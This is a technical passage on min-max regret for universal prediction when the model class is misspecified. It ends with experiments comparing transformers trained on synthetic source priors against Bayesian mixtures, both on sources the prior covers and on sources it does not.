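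where π is a prior over the wider set Φ, and I(π) is the mutual information between source and data. The derivation follows the redundancy-capacity theorem, since the subtracted term does not depend on Q. An opponent who chooses π can gain by including sources outside the class, because they make the true source harder to identify. But each such source is penalised by its distance from the class, since the benchmark does badly there too.

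With independent draws, that penalty grows in proportion to n, while the information can never exceed the capacity C_n(Φ) of the wider set. The average penalty under the best π therefore cannot exceed C_n(Φ) either. By Markov's inequality, sources more than ε bits per symbol away from the class have a total weight λ of at most C_n(Φ)/(nε). Removing them changes little, and the result is

C_n(Θ) ≤ min-max regret ≤ C_n(Θ_ε) + h(λ)/(1−λ)

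where Θ_ε is the class together with all sources within ε of it, and h(λ) is the entropy of a coin with bias λ.

For example, suppose the class contains only coins with biases from 25% to 75%, but the true coin may have any bias. For a million tosses, the set of all coins has a capacity of about 9.6 bits. With ε = 0.001, λ is below 0.01 and the last term is about 0.08 bits. The set Θ_ε extends the class's range of biases by only 1.6 percentage points at each end, which raises the capacity from 8.0 to 8.1 bits. The min-max regret is between about 8.0 and 8.2 bits, so it depends almost entirely on the models that the forecaster is compared with, and hardly at all on which other coins could have produced the data.

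This argument holds only if the capacity of the wider set grows more slowly than n, which rules out, for instance, the set of all stationary sources. The sources just outside the class must also not be much richer than the class itself.

Feder and Polyanskiy give an example in which the second condition fails. Each observation is an infinite list of numbers with independent Gaussian noise. In the wider set, the mean of the j-th number can lie anywhere from 0 to 2⁻ʲ, starting from j = 0. The class lets only the first mean vary and sets the others to zero. The capacity of the class grows like log n, but the capacity of Θ_ε grows like (log n)² for every ε. The misspecified regret grows only like log n. All the models in the class make identical forecasts for every number after the first, so a mixture of them has the same loss as the benchmark on those numbers, and its regret comes from the first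 number alone. Vituri and Feder conclude that the misspecified regret grows like (log n)², but this does not follow, because Θ_ε gives only an upper bound, which is loose in this example.

### Mixtures confined to the class

The min-max predictor in this theory is a mixture over the wider set Φ, which the forecaster may be unable to list. Vituri and Feder therefore also study predictors that mix only the models in Θ. For smooth exponential families and independent draws, they find that Jeffreys' prior is still asymptotically optimal when the closest model lies inside the parameter range. Its regret is then

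(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ C_J − (v/2) log₂ e

With one parameter, v is the actual variance of the data divided by the variance that the closest model predicts. With k parameters, v is a sum of k such ratios. If the source belongs to the class, v equals k and the formula gives the capacity.

The last term is again the average advantage of a fit in hindsight. If the data vary less than the model predicts, a fit in hindsight gains less from chance, so the closest model is a tougher benchmark. The regret can then exceed the capacity by up to 0.72 bits per parameter. The alternating sequence, whose count of heads hardly varies, is an extreme case and raised the regret from 4.6 to 5.3 bits. Vituri and Feder obtain the same limit for Markov sources in general.

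Regret can be higher when the closest model is at the edge of the range. In a numerical calculation for the class of coins from 25% to 75%, with a true coin of any bias, the best confined mixture had a worst regret about 0.3 bits above the capacity of the class. For 1,000 tosses, that is about 3.3 bits instead of 3.0. The mixture used the capacity-achieving prior, which has extra weight at the two ends.

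That extra weight is essential. Suppose the true coin has a 90% chance of heads, so the closest model is the 75% coin, at the edge of the class. Only models within about 0.1 percentage points of that edge predict nearly as well, and Jeffreys' prior gives them little combined weight. Its regret is therefore about 8.5 bits and grows like log₂ n, twice the usual rate. Two priors that perform almost equally well inside the class can thus perform quite differently outside it.

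### Predicting only the next symbol

*Universal Batch Learning Under The Misspecification Setting* (Vituri and Feder, 2024) extends the theory to a forecaster who sees n−1 training symbols and is scored only on the next one. The formula for the min-max regret has the same form, with the conditional mutual information in place of I(π). Vituri and Feder again prove an upper bound based on a slightly enlarged class.

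The theorem is weaker in this setting than it looks, because its error term vanishes more slowly than the regret as n grows. For coin tosses with n = 1,000 and the enlargement that Vituri and Feder use, the regret is about 0.0007 bits, but the proof allows an error of about 1 bit, which is vacuous for a single toss.

The numerical results in the Vituri and Feder paper of 2026 are more convincing. They give the min-max regret for coins as a multiple of 1/(2n) nats, the usual rate for one parameter:

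| Possible true biases | Biases in the class | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% | 0.871 | 0.980 |
| Any | 25% to 75% | 0.873 | 0.982 |
| Any | Any | 0.991 | 1.003 |

Allowing the true coin to lie outside the class raises the regret by only 0.2%. Coins far outside the class don't cause high regret, because the benchmark predicts them badly.

Vituri and Feder cite a theorem of Mourtada on the class of Gaussians with a known variance and an unknown mean. When the data may come from any distribution with a finite second moment, the min-max regret on the next observation after n others is ½ ln(1+1/n) nats per dimension, exactly the same as when the data come from a Gaussian in the class.

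A short calculation shows why mixing helps here. Suppose the models have a variance of 1 but the data have a variance of 10. A forecaster who uses the average of 100 observations as the model's mean has an expected regret of 10/200 nats, or 0.072 bits. The mixture under a flat prior has the same mean but a variance of 1 + 1/100. The added variance exactly offsets the extra error in the estimated mean, so the expected regret is 0.0072 bits, the same as if the models had the right variance.

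Regret can also be defined without assuming any source for the data. *Leave-one-out regret* takes a fixed set of n examples, hides each outcome in turn, asks for a forecast based on the others, and averages the regret. Suppose that points on a line are labelled "low" up to some unknown threshold and "high" beyond it. The neighbours of a hidden label nearly always determine it. Only the two points next to the threshold can be in doubt, so forecasting 50% there gives a total loss of at most 2 bits. An opponent who reveals the points one at a time, however, can always place the next one where the threshold might still be, which forces a loss of 1 bit per label. The class of threshold rules has a VC dimension of 1, and Fogel and Feder's paper on leave-one-out learning (November 2025) shows that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under leave-one-out regret.

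### Training a network on a prior

The expectation criterion depends on a prior as well as a class, so it can also fail when the source lies outside the prior. Experiments with neural networks can test this because the experimenter chooses the prior. In one such setup, a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, is trained to minimise its average log loss on sequences that each come from a source with freshly drawn parameters. This amounts to minimising average regret under the distribution from which the experimenter draws the parameters, so the best possible predictor is the mixture under that prior.

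In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) review earlier experiments of this kind. Müller and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks trained on samples from a prior learn to make the forecasts given by that prior's posterior. Grau-Moya and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers trained on randomly drawn tree-structured sources reached the same loss as a universal mixture for such sources. Raventós and colleagues, however, found that the rule a network learns for regression depends on how varied its training tasks are, and Panwar and colleagues reported departures from the Bayesian forecast on data from outside the training families.

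Feder and Urbanke worked with sources for which they could compute the mixture numerically, and asked how well it predicts a transformer's loss. In their simplest test, they trained one network on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins of every bias. On new coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the two corresponding mixtures.

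A harder test hides the structure of the source. Each symbol stands for a pair of values, one with 2 possibilities and the other with 8, and the two values follow independent Markov chains. A random table, redrawn for each sequence, translates the pairs into 16 labels. A forecaster who discovers which labels share a value has far fewer probabilities to learn. The mixture averages over all 259,459,200 distinguishable tables, so by the dominance bound its total loss is at most 28 bits higher than it would be if the table were given.

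After 1,024 symbols, the regrets on the next symbol, measured against the true source, were as follows:

| Predictor | Regret on the next symbol, in bits |
|---|---|
| Mixture under the training prior | 0.038 |
| Transformers with eight layers (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Mixture that ignores the pair structure | 0.124 |
| Transformers with two layers (two runs) | 0.134 and 0.143 |

The larger networks nearly match the mixture, although they cannot be checking every table. The smaller ones do slightly worse than a mixture that does not account for the structure. More training did not help the smaller networks much. With four times as many sequences, the gap between a two-layer network and the mixture fell only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, whereas doubling the training of an eight-layer network reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Minimising the average therefore leads to the mixture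 only if the network is large enough to represent it and is trained on enough sequences.

### Outside the training prior

For the mismatch test, Feder and Urbanke used a network trained on pairs of values with 8 possibilities each. The same table matched each pair to one of 64 labels throughout training. They then shuffled the labels at random and kept the new arrangement for the whole test sequence. The source was still a simple Markov chain, but under the old table its two values no longer changed independently.

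The training prior gives no weight to such sources, so the mixture keeps shifting weight toward the best pair of independent chains. Its regret against the true source approaches a limit that Feder and Urbanke calculated in advance from the entropies. For one group of sources, this limit was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the regret was 2.299 bits for the mixture and 2.309 for the transformer.

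Nearly all of this regret would remain however long the sequence, because even the closest source in the training family is a poor model of the data. Both predictors are only about 0.06 or 0.07 bits per symbol worse than that source, so their regret in the misspecified sense is small. In a second group of sources, with more evenly spread probabilities, the mixture and the transformer had regrets of 1.039 and 1.040 bits. Ignoring the data and giving all 64 labels equal probability would have given a regret of about 1.05 bits, so the average-case guarantee was of almost no use there.

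The agreement between transformer and mixture is more informative on shuffled sequences than on sequences that the prior often produces. Training rewards a network for matching the mixture on the common sequences, and shuffled ones are extremely rare under the prior. The network could have predicted them differently, perhaps better, but it predicted them poorly, as the mixture did.

A different prior would have avoided most of the damage. For example, a forecaster could keep half the weight on the training family and give the other half to a mixture of all Markov chains on 64 symbols. If the source belongs to the training family, this adds at most 1 bit to her total regret. If someone shuffles the labels, a counting bound for Laplace's rule limits her regret to about 0.25 bits per symbol, averaged over 100,000 symbols. The mixture would help little on a sequence of 1,024 symbols, because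 she would see each of the 64 labels only about 16 times. The equivalent for a transformer would be to include sources from this mixture in the training data.

In another test, Feder and Urbanke changed the source after 256 symbols by replacing the transition probabilities of one or both values. The mixture assumes that a source never changes, so it keeps counting the old data as evidence. With both values changed, the transformer's extra regret was still 0.350 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, close to the predicted 0.345, which is twice the extra regret when only one value changes. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the doubling is weaker evidence for Bayesian behaviour than the regret is.

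These experiments used artificial sources with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million parameters, and some of the smaller networks had only one training run. They also tested only a few departures from the prior, chosen so that the mixture's response could be calculated. A match in loss does not show that the network computes a posterior internally, since other procedures could give similar forecasts.

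Extending the results to language models requires a further assumption. Feder and Urbanke suggest that on text unlike its training data, a language model's excess loss should persist however long the prompt is, as in the shuffling test. But nobody knows what prior human texts come from, or whether a stable one exists, so nobody can compute the mixture or check for a limit like 2.237 bits. They also cite Falck and colleagues, who derived a condition that Bayesian forecasts must meet when the order of the data carries no information, and found that language models violate it.
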